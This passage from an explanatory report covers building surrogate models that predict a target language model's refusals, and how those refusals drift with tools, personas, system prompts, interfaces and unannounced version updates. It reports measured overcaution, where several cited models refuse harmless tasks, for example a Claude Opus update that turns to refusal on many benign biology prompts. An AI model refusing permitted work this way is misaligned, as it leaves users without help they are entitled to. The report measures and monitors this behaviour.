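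The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, but this harm signal had to be considerably stronger than in chat before the models refused. A surrogate trained on chat might therefore still rank requests usefully and mainly need a higher threshold, though that may not be enough because partly different neurons contributed to the signal with and without tools.

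Personas usually have a smaller effect. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, while they answered as a person of a given race, gender, religion or disability status. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness ratings with a persona and none without one. A surrogate trained on its replies without personas would have had no refusals to learn from. Qwen2.5 32B, a later model of the same size, never refused these ratings with or without a persona. The paper concludes that the choice of model and task affects refusals more than the persona does.

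Operator instructions also affect some models more than others. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their biology prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of three other companies' models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Refusals can also depend on how a model is accessed. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a 2026 paper on how deployment settings affect answers to pseudo-science, one model version refused to rate an ethnonationalist claim in all 15 runs through one interface, but gave it the same score every time through the API.

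A surrogate's builder should therefore collect the target's replies through the interface that people will use, with the same instructions and tools. If the instructions or tools vary between users, the surrogate needs them as input along with the prompt, and its training data must include enough combinations for it to learn their effects.

### New versions and unannounced changes

Weidener and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus on 141 identical prompts give the clearest measurement of how a new version of the target affects a surrogate. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, the model's majority decision over five runs stayed the same on every prompt. Between 4.6 and 4.7, it changed on 23 prompts, always from answering to refusing. A surrogate that copied version 4.6 perfectly would therefore match 4.5 on every prompt but would match 4.7 on only 118 (84%). Of the 23 changes, 21 were on the 47 harmless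 prompts, where the surrogate would match 4.7 only 55% of the time.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused less by default than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. A surrogate's owner therefore can't assume that an update has made the target model stricter, or that it has made it more permissive.

Al Hasan and Biswas argue that refusal behaviour is fairly stable within a model family. On benign prompts from ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups, Llama 2 7B refused 6.6% and Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6%. But when Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used personas to have the same two models rate offensive texts, Llama 2 refused 76.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 refused 6.1%. Two versions with similar refusal rates on one set of prompts can therefore differ widely on another.

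Refusals can change even when a developer is trying to change something else. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sound warmer reduced its refusals on 14,000 medical prompts from 633 to 50. The same kind of training increased refusals in a small Mistral model, from 60 to 91 on the medical prompts and from 14 to 147 on trivia questions.

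Changes outside the model can matter just as much. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Anthropic could therefore remove almost three-quarters of these refusals by changing only the classifier.

Users may not learn of such changes. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked several models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no announcement from OpenAI. GPT-5 showed no such rise. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the jump probably involved about four of them. The researchers normally tested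 each model on a page once per round.

Single runs can be misleading. When Dai and colleagues ran a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular rounds. The model's policy might have changed, or it might have answered by chance in the earlier rounds.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer names for specific versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times since introducing the name in May 2024. A surrogate's owner should use and record the specific version name where one exists, but companies can still change a system prompt or a safety classifier without changing that name.

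### Checks before use and after an update

Before using a surrogate on new kinds of prompts, its builder can leave whole datasets out of training and test the surrogate on them, as Faulkner and colleagues did. A random split puts prompts with the same source, style and topics in both the training and test sets, so it mostly tests familiar material. The builder should also choose the surrogate's settings and threshold without using the held-out dataset, and report agreement on each dataset separately. If agreement is 96% on most datasets and 70% on one, the 70% is a better warning than the average of how low agreement might fall on an unfamiliar dataset.

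Held-out datasets only approximate the prompts that users will send. A direct check is to run a small random sample of those prompts through both models and compare their decisions. If the surrogate agreed with the target on 95% of the original test prompts but on only 170 of 200 new ones (85%), the 95% Wilson interval for agreement on the new prompts would be 79% to 89%, so 200 prompts would be enough to show that the original score no longer holds.

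If the target rarely refuses, a random sample of prompts contains few refusals. The evaluator can sample separately from the prompts that the surrogate flags as refusals and those it doesn't. Suppose the surrogate flags 3% of traffic, and the evaluator checks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged prompts. The target refuses 70 of the flagged prompts and 2 of the unflagged ones. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives an overall agreement of 0.03 × 0.70 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 97.2%. But the refusals that the surrogate catches make up 2.1% of traffic and those it misses make up 1.9%, so it misses almost half of the target's refusals. That estimate is based on only two missed refusals, so the evaluator should check more unflagged prompts before relying on it.

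Fresh labels can also show whether changing the surrogate's threshold is enough to fix it, or whether it now ranks prompts so poorly that it needs new training examples.

After an update, the evaluator should rerun a fixed set of prompts to find out what has changed. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift D between two versions as the share of prompts on which their decisions differ, and recommends testing every update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. The drift limits the damage to a surrogate. If the surrogate matched the old version on a share s of the prompts whose decision changed, then

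new agreement = old agreement + D(1 − 2s).

If the old agreement is 94%, the drift D is 10% and s is 0.9, the new agreement is 86%. On the same prompts, agreement cannot change by more than D.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that some of the measured drift can come from randomness in the target and mistakes by the judge. The evaluator therefore needs to run the old version twice and compare the difference between those runs with the difference between versions. Results by topic also matter, because an overall score can hide a change concentrated in a few topics. Opus 4.7 changed its decision on 45% of Weidener and colleagues' harmless prompts but on only 2% of the others.

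Finding no changed decisions in a small set of prompts doesn't prove that none changed elsewhere. If none of n independent prompts changes, the 95% upper limit on the share of decisions that changed is about 3/n. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the same decisions on 141 prompts, so the limit there is about 2%, and it applies only to similar biology prompts.

Relabelling a test set every day would be expensive, so a cheaper check can help the evaluator decide when to do it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months, using the log-probabilities of a single token. The checks found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. This method can't monitor services that hide log-probabilities, and it may miss a change to a separate safety classifier. In either case, the evaluator can rerun a few dozen prompts on a schedule and relabel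 the full set if the refusal rate changes.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies automatically block any update that fails their tests until someone has reviewed it. A surrogate's owner usually can't block the target's updates, but can stop relying on the surrogate until it passes again when tested on labels from the new version. If it fails, the owner should retrain it on those labels, because the old ones would teach it the previous version's behaviour on prompts where the target's decision has changed.
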